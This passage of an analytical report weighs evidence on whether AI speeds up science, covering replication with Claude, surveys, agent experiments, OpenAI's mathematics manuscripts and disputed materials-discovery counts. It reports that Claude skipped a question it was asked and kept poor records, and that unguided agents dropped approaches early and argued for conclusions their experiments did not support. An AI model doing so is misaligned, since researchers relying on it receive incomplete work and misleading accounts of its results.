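The last column corrects the definition of when a county switched, a problem that accurate data collection could not fix. Claude counted a California county as having switched when it joined a particular state programme, which was the right rule for the 2020 paper. But from 2020, California mailed a ballot to every voter in every county, and Utah and Washington had already switched completely. This left no counties without the policy for comparison, so the new elections provide almost no evidence about its effect. With the corrected definition, the estimated Democratic gain is three times Claude's figure,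 though it is only weakly distinguishable from zero.

Hall had also asked whether the effects changed after 2018, but Claude skipped that question. Straus found that, in the versions of the analysis that allow for county trends, the turnout effect fell from 2.3 points to between 0.1 and 0.5, probably because the comparison counties were by then mailing ballots too. The roughly two-point rise that Hall's essay reports from the extended data therefore comes mostly from the elections in the original paper.

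Straus and Hall judged Claude's errors to be much more serious where it went beyond the original design and devised its own analyses. Claude also kept poor records of how it collected the data. So the demonstration supports a very large task speed-up for applying a known analysis to new data, as long as someone who knows the subject checks whether the analysis still makes sense.

### From one task to a researcher's year

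Replication is well suited to automation because the target is known in advance. Xu and Yang (2026) built a workflow that ran the same standard statistical checks on 92 published studies. Researchers choose the checks, and the software obtains each study's data, reconciles the formats and runs the code. According to Hall, earlier projects of similar size took the team three to four years. If journals routinely checked papers this way, science would become more reliable, even without any new findings.

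A researcher's whole output is harder to multiply. For a tenfold gain, AI has to eliminate at least 90% of the hours each result takes. Suppose that collecting data, coding and drafting take up 60% of a project and become a hundred times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6/100, or about 41%, of its old time, and the researcher finishes about 2.5 times as many projects. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, divides empirical work into choosing a question, analysing data, experimenting, writing and publishing, and argues that AI contributes least to choosing the question. This is the judgement of two research assistants about their own work, without measurements. The publishing stage is easier to document, and Iyer puts the average time for peer review at more than 100 days.

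Hall's laboratory also grew, which affects the calculation. He mentions about eight projects by his fellows in two months. If ten fellows worked full time, they spent 20 person-months, or 2.5 per project. For a tenfold gain per person, the average project would have needed about 25 person-months without AI. Hall says only that any one of the projects would have taken "many months" of intensive focus, and several were still under way when he wrote.

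### The survey of social scientists

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on Hall's disciplines. It surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. About 81% had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used coding agents every week. Weekly use of coding agents was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and about 5% in education, communication and public health.

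Anthropic compared the output that agent users and non-users reported for the previous six months, adjusting for discipline and career stage. Users had started about 10% more empirical projects than non-users and posted about 75% more working papers, which are drafts that researchers circulate before a journal accepts them. They had not submitted more new papers to journals.

The 75% difference amounts to about half a paper, which implies that non-users posted roughly 0.7 working papers in six months and users roughly 1.2. With a tenfold gain, users would have posted nearly seven. Submissions may not have risen because few researchers had used agents for long, or because agents help more with starting a paper than with finishing one.

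Anthropic points out that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit. Anthropic sells the most widely used of these agents and recruited respondents by offering them access to it, so the sample probably over-represents enthusiasts. Even so, 70% of respondents rated AI higher for helping people write publishable papers than for improving social science as a whole.

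The survey is the baseline for a randomized experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code. Random assignment keeps early adopters from skewing the comparison. In May 2026 Anthropic said that the experiment was still running and that it would publish the results later.

### Agents without a guide

Hall found that his agents needed people to supply ideas and judgement, so he hired more people. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without that guidance. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public at the time, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. An agent running Claude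 Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for computing for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The original authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own early approaches, but they also found that the experiments were badly chosen and did not support the conclusions.

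Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures through the agents' logs. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never tried a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

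A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software, failed in much the same way. Unlike the first agent, which had relied mainly on artificial changes to its data, Sol did find a real dataset. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work and had their own answers to compare it with. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents had only days, while the original authors had worked for months, but the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number.

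Since no human guided the agents, the study does not measure how much a researcher gains by steering them. It is evidence against getting a tenfold gain by handing whole projects to agents and collecting publishable papers, at least for questions this open and models of mid-2026. Hall's own experience also suggests this. On the night of the Texas Senate primaries, he and a colleague made 24% trading on prediction markets, using their own statistical model and a dashboard built by Claude. Agents trading the same markets alone produced plausible reasoning but nothing they could act on.

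### Scientists who use AI and scientists who do not

A much larger study seems to show a gain of about threefold. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, searched 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

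Most of this evidence concerns older technology. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data and images. Hao and colleagues call their results for recent language models preliminary. They also excluded computer science, mathematics and the social sciences, so the 3.02 figure cannot confirm or refute Hall's claim.

It also isn't a causal multiplier, because Hao and colleagues compared two groups of people rather than the same people with and without AI. Scientists who take up AI may have more money, better data, larger networks or more ambition.

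Hao and colleagues, at least when they trace careers, count someone as an AI scientist if they have published an AI paper. This can also inflate the apparent gain, because people who publish a lot have more chances to publish a paper that uses AI. Suppose that nine in ten scientists write 2 papers and the tenth writes 20, that every paper has the same 0.75% chance of using AI, and that AI has no effect on output. Scientists with at least one AI paper would then average about 11 papers and the rest about 3.6, a ratio of 3.1. The example is invented, but it shows that this way of counting could produce the whole headline figure by itself.

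Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes differences in talent or position a less likely explanation. The arithmetical problem remains, because if two scientists start out alike, the one who goes on to write more is still more likely to write an AI paper. A better test would follow each scientist before and after a first AI paper, as researchers did with developers. Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

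To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of the space a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. This suggests that AI draws people towards subjects with plenty of data, but not that science as a whole lost 4.63% of its topics, since AI papers were under 1% of the total and researchers kept writing the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as many people working around a popular result without building on each other's work. If three times as many papers cluster on the same questions, knowledge will grow by less than a factor of three.

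### Looking for the acceleration

If AI multiplied many researchers' output by ten, the increase would be visible in their field's total number of papers. If researchers are equally productive to begin with and a share *a* of them adopts a tool that multiplies output by *m*, the field's total rises by a factor of 1 + *a*(*m* − 1). With adoption at 39%, as among the economists in Anthropic's survey, a tenfold gain would multiply the number of papers by 4.5. Adoption across the field is surely lower, because the survey attracted people who wanted the tool, but even at 10% the total would nearly double.

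In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for such a rise on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. He used records going back about 20 years and the full text of around 70,000 papers. Among the large categories, only artificial intelligence stood out, with more than four times as many papers as a few years earlier. Elsewhere he found at most a slight, recent acceleration. Papers had no more figures, tables or theorems than before. Links to code had become more common, but there was no jump after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

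Whether output per author rose depended on how Brand counted it. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 were putting their names on noticeably more papers a year, but the rise disappeared when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If four people who used to write one paper each now put all four names on every paper, each is credited with four papers instead of one, while the group still produces four.

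Brand also tested whether researchers were using AI to check their mathematics. He used GPT-5.4 to review 4,800 proofs, reasoning that authors who had already run such a check would have removed the errors a model can catch. If anything, the error rate was higher in 2025 than before. He did not verify the errors himself, so the true rate is uncertain. But the model's mistakes would affect the comparison between years only if they were more common in its reviews of recent papers than of older ones.

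His preferred explanations are that researchers adopt the tools slowly, that they have limited attention for understanding what a model produces, and that heavy use is expensive. Coding agents spread among social scientists only around the end of 2025, and much of Brand's evidence ends that year. So his analysis is strong evidence against a large gain from the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, but only weak evidence against one from the agents Hall uses.

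### More papers and the pace of science

Even ten times as many papers would not show that science was progressing ten times as fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil and co-authored the experiment with unguided agents, call the gap between output and progress the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, held steady or slowed.

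One of those measures comes from a survey in which scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries. They rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s about equally important, despite the vast growth in papers and funding. Another is the age of the winning work. In 1970, 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries dated from the previous 20 years, and by 2015 only 50% did. Other researchers have found that new papers and patents are less likely to displace earlier work, and economists found that research productivity is falling.

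Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that each measure has faults. Prize committees may have a longer queue of worthy candidates. The measure of displacement depends on citation habits and fails to count AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as disruptive. Still, it would be odd for so many different measures to miss a 500-fold rise in the pace of discovery.

The history doesn't show that extra papers are worthless, because the baseline is again unknown. If discoveries have become harder to make, the extra research may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this explanation and point out that people have wrongly declared whole fields exhausted before. They think progress depends on new ways of understanding a subject, and that AI is likely to widen the gap between paper output and progress by making papers easier to produce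 without removing the real obstacles. This is a forecast, and they allow that some fields may be exceptions.

### The optimists' reply

AI could increase research most directly by removing the scarcity of researchers. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that expanding research has meant hiring less able people, and cites an estimate that this has lowered average ability among American researchers by 37% to 53%. Copies of an AI researcher would not get worse as their number grew. They could also absorb a field's literature almost at once, which takes people years, and combine ideas from more subjects than any one person knows.

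Smith's best example of the last point comes from OpenAI. Thousands of its agents each studied the effect of switching off a gene in the mouse brain and searched the literature for explanations. OpenAI's team estimated that people working through the genes one at a time would have needed months to a year. The agents produced a list of leads, which researchers still have to test in experiments.

Much of the argument depends on agents being able to work as independent researchers, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do. Smith grants that AI seems slower to improve at open-ended conceptual work and that people may remain the bottleneck there, but he would bet against that lasting much longer. He also expects AI to nearly eliminate the time scientists spend on theory, though he says theory is usually the short part of the cycle. If collecting data takes four years and explaining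 them takes one, instant explanation makes the cycle 1.25 times as fast.

Smith calls the present examples minor and preliminary, so he is not claiming that the tenfold gain has arrived. Hall claims that it has, and his best reply to the flat publication counts is probably that they leave out his group's software, tests of AI models and live forecasts, which never become journal articles. This is fair, but it makes the claim harder to check because nobody has counted earlier products of this kind.

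### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

In mathematics, one can separate the number of results from their correctness and importance, because a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced largely by a model it had not made public. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The table shows how much the release's apparent output depends on what one counts.

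| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
| Groups of related results | 372 |
| Main results with a computer-checked proof, late November | About 42% |
| Manuscripts OpenAI withdrew within a day | 3 |
| Other manuscripts OpenAI revised | 14 |

The first figure, from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, implies a success rate of at most about 18%, or 9% if each group of results answers one problem. Either rate would be remarkable for open research questions if the questions were hard and the answers correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how hard the set was.

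The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct. Experts have studied few of them closely, so the 0.4% withdrawn is not an error rate. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the 14 revisions corrected proofs, assumptions and citations. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

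OpenAI supplied proofs for many of the others in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. By 29 November, these proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs not checked in Lean.

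A random sample of the unverified manuscripts would give a better estimate of the fatal error rate than either the withdrawals or Sutherland's impression. If experts checked 50 and found fatal errors in 5, the rate among the rest would probably be between 3% and 22%.

A successful check in Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original problem and whether the result is new, so a correct proof can add less than claimed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results, each with a proof in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

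Opinions on the results' importance vary widely. The October release claims results on famous questions, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard some computing tasks are. If even one such proof holds, it could matter more than hundreds of the other results. Michael Douglas of Harvard University spoke of a new era for mathematics. Several others doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself.

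Many of the texts are also hard to use. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. If an expert needs two weeks to understand each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 30 years of expert time. The time mathematicians have for reading then limits how fast the field progresses, as the shared facility did in the invented example of confirmed findings.

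The release therefore supports a large multiplier for one company's output of mathematical manuscripts. It does not establish a multiplier for mathematicians, because they did not produce most of the manuscripts and cannot yet use the model.

### What would refute a tenfold gain

For individual researchers, the best test is a randomized trial like Anthropic's, but a ratio below 10 between the two groups' output would not disprove a tenfold gain. Some people will ignore the tool they receive, and some in the comparison group will buy their own. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other use agents, a true tenfold gain would make the first group only about 2.9 times as productive as the second. The claim fails if the whole interval for the ratio lies below 2.9. With 200 people in each group and a true gain of 75% in working papers, the ratio would be about 1.4, with an interval of about 1.2 to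 1.6 if papers arrive at random. A year of data would therefore be enough to reject a tenfold gain in working papers.

Counting working papers would not test whether researchers produce more knowledge, which is Hall's real ambition. To test that, the trial would need reviewers to judge the papers without knowing which group produced them, and it would have to track the papers through journals and replications for several years. The claim about value fails if the reviewers judge a year's work with agents to be clearly less valuable than ten years' work without them. Hall's narrower example could still be true, since agents could extend old studies ten times as fast even if researchers as a whole gained very little.

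Researchers should measure a field's gain by counting the findings that independent teams have confirmed and that later work relies on. A tenfold gain for economics would mean as many of these findings in one year as in ten ordinary years, after adjusting for growth in funding and staff. The claim is refuted if the interval estimate for the gain lies entirely below 10 and the count has allowed enough time for confirmation, perhaps five years. The same count helps test the claim about individuals. If 39% of economists use agents and each produces ten times as many sound findings, the field's total should rise about 4.5-fold. A smaller rise would mean either that the individual gains were smaller or that economists could not check and use all the extra work.

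## Materials discovery: counting new materials

New materials should be the easiest findings to confirm and count, because each one is a physical object. Chemists can make a compound, measure it and send a sample to another laboratory, and public databases list the compounds already known. But two widely quoted figures for AI in this field aren't valid counts of new materials. One is a 44% rise in discoveries, from a study that its author's university has disowned. The other is "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", Google DeepMind's description of a set of crystals that mostly exist only as calculations.

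### The 44% study

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American firm. The firm had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed compounds with the properties they asked for. It had assigned their 221 teams at random to three waves, starting in May 2022 and about six months apart, so the teams still waiting served as a comparison group. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes.

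He counted a material as discovered when the laboratory added it to an internal database of compounds fit for use in products. By his figures, each scientist averaged about 0.43 discoveries a year before the tool arrived, so the 44% increase meant roughly one extra material per scientist every five years. The gains were smaller at later stages of product development, much as they are in software. He reasonably explained that new materials take time to reach a prototype and that prototyping may be a bottleneck. The result was believable, but nobody outside the firm could see the database.

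Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where two leading economists, Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, repeated the numbers without questioning them. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service among the bodies that referred to the study.

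Most of this account of how the study was discredited comes from *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Dugan and Lahart. On 5 January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Later that month, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about a web address that combined its name with the word "research". The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

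Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The two professors added that nobody should rely on the findings, and arXiv has since withdrawn the paper.

MIT kept the outcome of its review confidential, so exactly what Toner-Rodgers did is not publicly known. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the data-use agreement, after the company wanted to pull out. Either way, outsiders cannot trace any of his numbers to a laboratory's records.

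### Why the design was no protection

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if someone carried it out, and a paper can easily describe random assignment that never happened.

The same goes for the statistical checks. Toner-Rodgers repeated his analysis with several alternative methods and reported nearly identical results. That would normally be reassuring, but all the methods used the same spreadsheet. If someone wrote a short program that invented 1,018 scientists and added 44% to the output of those with AI, every method would find a gain of about 44%. Inventing 10,000 scientists would make the confidence interval even narrower, because the interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the data are real.

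Several simple checks could have raised suspicion earlier, and the simplest is to compare an estimate with its standard error. In his table on the quality of the new materials, Toner-Rodgers marked an estimate of 0.0014, with a standard error of 0.008, as significant at the 5% level. An estimate has to be about twice its standard error to reach that level, and this one is less than a fifth of its standard error. Even if 0.0014 is a misprint for 0.014, the ratio is only 1.75. Honest authors make such mistakes too, so the error proved nothing by itself, but it was a reason to ask for the data and code.

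Changes between drafts were another clue. In April 2024 the paper had 421 teams, and AI generated more than three-quarters of the ideas. By September it had 221 teams, and the share was 57%. A supervisor would want to know why an author dropped nearly half the teams from a finished experiment, though there can be good reasons for doing so.

A materials scientist could have spotted problems that economists missed. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, points out that very few companies spread so many researchers so evenly over metals, ceramics, polymers and biomaterials. The paper scored a material's quality by how closely properties such as how much it bends light matched target values, whereas an industrial laboratory would probably care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture. The blogger also distrusted the paper because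 it reported a clear result on every question, which is a fair reason for suspicion, although some real experiments do produce results that clear.

The most direct check was to ask the company. Stuart Buck, an early critic of the paper, says in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) that it should be normal to ask "how did you actually get this amazing data anyway?" The person asking should look up the company's contact details independently, because an author can supply a false address, like the web address that resembled Corning's, along with false data.

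A stricter version would make data provenance a formal test. Someone with no stake in the result would pick entries at random and trace each one to a record that the author does not control, such as a laboratory notebook, a stored sample or a patent application. If a share *f* of the entries is invented, the chance that *n* random picks all turn out genuine is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a fifth of the entries invented, 20 picks would all turn out genuine only about 1% of the time, and if every entry is invented, one pick is enough to show it. A journal editor can make these checks in confidence, so firms can stay anonymous in print, as they often have good reason to do.

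In September 2025, after the paper had been withdrawn, the European Union's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science "by almost 40%". Science|Business, a news service on research policy, asked several materials scientists where the figure could have come from, and none could name any source except the withdrawn study. The Commission did not deny that the study was the source. Anthony Cheetham, a materials chemist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, knew of no research that had measured AI's effect on patents in the field. The withdrawal therefore leaves the size of AI's effect on materials research unmeasured, but doesn't show that there is no effect.

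### How 2.2 million crystals became 800 years

Google DeepMind's claim has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because the company published its predictions for others to examine. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that a system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME generates some candidates by altering known crystals and others from chemical formulas, and a neural network predicts which are stable. A standard physics calculation, density functional theory, then checks the predictions, and the network trains on the results.

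The "800 years" is a human-time equivalent, which is a number of items divided by the rate at which people used to produce them:

years = *N* / *r*

Merchant and Cubuk give the figures needed to reproduce the division, though they do not write it out. They put the number of new materials found with earlier computational methods at 28,000 over the previous decade, or 2,800 a year. Dividing 2.2 million by 2,800 a year gives 786 years.

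The result depends on which crystals go into *N*. A crystal counts as stable if it would not break down into other compounds with lower total energy. The 2.2 million new crystals pass this test against the compounds known before GNoME, but only 380,000 still pass when the test also includes the other new crystals. Merchant and Cubuk use the 380,000 when they compare the total number of stable materials before and after GNoME.

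It also depends on *r* staying constant for eight centuries, but computational searches were getting faster anyway as computers and methods improved. The 20% growth rate in the last row of the table is illustrative, not measured.

| Crystals counted | Past rate | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 2,800 a year | 786 years |
| 380,000 | 2,800 a year | 136 years |
| 2.2 million | 2,800 in the first year, then 20% more each year | About 28 years |

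All three rows measure years of computer searching, which differ greatly from years of "knowledge" in the ordinary sense. Laboratory work is a separate baseline. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the *Nature* paper behind the announcement, reports that decades of experiments had catalogued about 20,000 crystals that count as stable by calculation. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biology also expresses progress in human time, but he uses a better unit, a major discovery that other scientists have taken up.

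The announcement contains a better multiplier than 800. Merchant and Cubuk report that the share of GNoME's candidates that passed the physics calculation rose from under 10% to over 80%. For the same number of calculations, a researcher gets at least eight times as many stable crystals. This multiplier has a defined quantity and baseline, and anyone with the candidates and enough computing power could check it.

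### New, credible and useful

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined whether the predicted crystals counted as discoveries. They required a compound to be new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions. Toner-Rodgers quoted this finding in a footnote as a reason AI tools need skilled scientists to work with them.

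Merchant and Cubuk of DeepMind searched the literature and found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's 380,000 predicted crystals. This partly supports GNoME's credibility, since it shows that some of the predicted compounds exist. The 736 crystals cannot count as extra output caused by AI, because the chemists made them without GNoME's help. The proportion made, about 0.2%, is also not a success rate, because it only counts crystals that chemists happened to make for their own reasons.

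The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley where AI plans the recipes, tested synthesis directly. Merchant and Cubuk credited it with more than 41 new materials. The later paper *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025) states that the A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds and reported 43, including 36 successes and 7 partial successes. By then, critics had raised four types of problem with the 36 successes, although they marked only three of the 36 as structures already reported.

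The 2025 paper tested novelty with software that compares the geometry of crystals. Within seconds, the software found a close match for each of the 43 compounds in the main database of inorganic crystals. Two were already there with the same composition. Most of the dispute is about compounds that closely match a known one but differ in composition. For example, the closest match to an A-Lab compound of zinc, chromium, iron and oxygen is a known compound of zinc, chromium and oxygen. The A-Lab compound's composition differs only in that iron replaces a quarter of the chromium.

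Whether a product counts as a new compound depends partly on how its atoms are arranged. A prediction puts each atom in a definite place, but in a real sample, similar atoms such as iron and chromium may be scattered at random over the same places. The product may then be only a blend of known materials. The A-Lab's success rate for new compounds is therefore 57% (33 of 58) if one excludes only the three already reported, and zero if one excludes every compound with a close match to a known material. The first standard is probably too lenient, and the second is probably too strict because a small change in composition can matter a great deal. The A-Lab would still deserve credit for automation if none of its compounds were new, because a robot that can work out how to make a requested compound is useful to chemists.

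Opinion had changed little by autumn 2025. Cheetham and Seshadri told Science|Business that "most recent claims of new materials have not been substantiated", though they agreed that machine learning was speeding up conventional simulations. Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth was more positive. He thought the grandest claims by American technology companies did not quite hold up, but saw undeniable progress in universities and industry. He also said that machine learning and similar methods had been speeding up the field for 20 years. A "no AI" baseline would therefore have to exclude two decades of tools that materials scientists now treat as ordinary.

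Berend Smit, a chemical engineer in Lausanne, said that AI cannot yet predict whether a new material will perform well, because there is too little experimental data and people have to make the measurements. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a 2026 review, still repeats the original count, crediting GNoME with 2.2 million stable crystals. That number does not measure how many of the crystals anyone has since made or used.

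### From candidates to usable materials

The invented numbers in the table show how far a count of candidates can be from a count of usable materials. In this example, a laboratory considers 1,000 candidate compounds a year, and AI raises this to 100,000. The extra candidates are worse on average, so a smaller share survives each step.

| Step | Without AI | AI, every valid candidate tried | AI, 1,000 tried at random | AI, best 1,000 tried |
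|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| New and valid | 500 (50%) | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| Synthesis attempts | 500 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made | 200 (40%) | 2,000 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| Useful | 10 (5%) | 40 (2%) | 2 (2%) | 25 (5%) |
| Multiplier for useful materials | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

If the laboratory could try every valid candidate, the multiplier would be 100 × (20/50) × (10/40) × (2/5), or 4. But that would require 40 times as many synthesis attempts as before, and the cost per useful material would probably rise. If the number of attempts only doubles, which is more realistic, the result depends on which candidates the laboratory tries. If it picks them at random, it finds fewer useful materials than it did without AI. If AI can also rank the candidates so that half the attempts succeed and 5% of the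 synthesized materials are useful, the laboratory gets 25 useful materials from 1,000 attempts, compared with 10 from 500 without AI.

Most of the gain then comes from ranking the candidates. A system that generated no new candidates but doubled the share of synthesis attempts that produced a useful material would double the laboratory's output without any more attempts. Announcements that lead with the number of candidates leave out the effect of ranking.

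### Who should do the counting

A sound count of new materials would include a compound only after it passes three checks by people outside the company that built the AI. First, an independent laboratory makes the compound from the published recipe. Second, crystallographers confirm its structure and compare it with known compounds, including disordered ones. Third, another laboratory measures whether it outperforms a named existing material at a named task. The quantity to measure is the number of compounds that pass all three checks per year for the same research budget.

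To measure the multiplier, a funding agency could give a set of laboratories equal budgets for testing compounds proposed by AI and compounds proposed by chemists without it, without telling the laboratories which were which. Suppose the chemists' list yields 5 useful materials and the AI list 12, a ratio of 2.4 with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 9. That would refute a tenfold gain but leave open whether AI helped at all. Detecting a smaller gain would take far more data. If AI raised discoveries by 44%, the trial would need roughly 50 useful materials from the chemists' list and 70 from the AI list before the interval excluded no effect.

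The "800 years" claim needs a different test, which depends on whether it counts predicted crystals or materials that people can make. If it counts predicted crystals, the figure is just the result of a division, and better counts of *N* and *r* can correct it. If it counts materials that people can make, sampling could refute it. Suppose the 20,000 stable crystals known from experiments took 50 years to find (the 50 is a guess). Laboratories then found 400 a year, and 800 years' worth would be 320,000, so chemists would have to be able to make 84% of GNoME's 380,000 crystals. An independent group could draw 100 at random, discard any that are already known, and try to make each of the rest a fixed number of times. If 60 of the 100 were both new and makeable, the upper limit of the estimate for the whole set would be about 70%, and the claim would fail. A failed synthesis does not prove that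 a compound is impossible to make, so the group should agree on the number of attempts with DeepMind before it starts.

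## Scientific output: the estimate of two to sixteen times

In the materials example, a hundred times as many candidate compounds did little good unless the laboratory could choose well among them and make them. Hands-on work also limits the gains estimated for science as a whole in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (5 November 2026), by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and six colleagues. The paper estimates that today's AI, if fully adopted, could multiply research output by about 1.4 to 2, depending on the field. If AI took over all the work that needs no hands, the estimated factor would be 15 or 16 in desk-based fields and 3 to 4 in laboratory fields.

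All of these factors come from scenarios, which are calculations of what would follow from stated assumptions. The report's measurements cover what researchers use Claude for, not how much more they produce. Some coverage presents scenario results as observed gains. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, says that Claude has raised statisticians' output to 2.02 times its old level, an increase nobody has observed, and describes the scenario behind the number only much later.

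### What 207,049 sessions show

According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a long Korean summary, the sample runs from 2 August to 30 September 2026. It contains 128,914 sessions in Claude's general products and 78,135 in Claude Code, all on personal plans. A language model classified each session as research or not, then assigned it to one of 7,262 tasks in 34 fields. The tasks come from SciNet, a catalogue of scientific work that Althoff and Cristian Alamos built with the help of language models. SciNet includes estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task.

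The researchers tested the classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. It chose the right field for 83% of them and the right task for 69%. The task figure fell to 64% when they left out transcripts that still contained the wording of the label. The broad pattern probably holds despite these errors, because keeping only the sessions that the classifier labelled with high confidence changed the report's correlations by at most 0.04, though high-confidence labels can also be wrong.

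The table compares the share of research time that each kind of work takes with its share of sessions.

| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and data gathering as the most important areas for AI to help with. Researchers use Claude less for these two kinds of work, relative to the time they take, than for any other kind in the table. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) notes that the respondents came mainly from the life and health sciences and that all actively used AI.

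Data from OpenAI, a rival company, show a similar concentration. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

Neither study's counts can be converted into a speed-up. A researcher who needs ten sessions to fix one graph adds ten to the count for data analysis, while a colleague who delegates a whole analysis in one session adds one. Sessions also differ greatly in size. The work in an average session of Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers, would take a person 10.3 hours, more than twice as long as the work in an ordinary Claude session.

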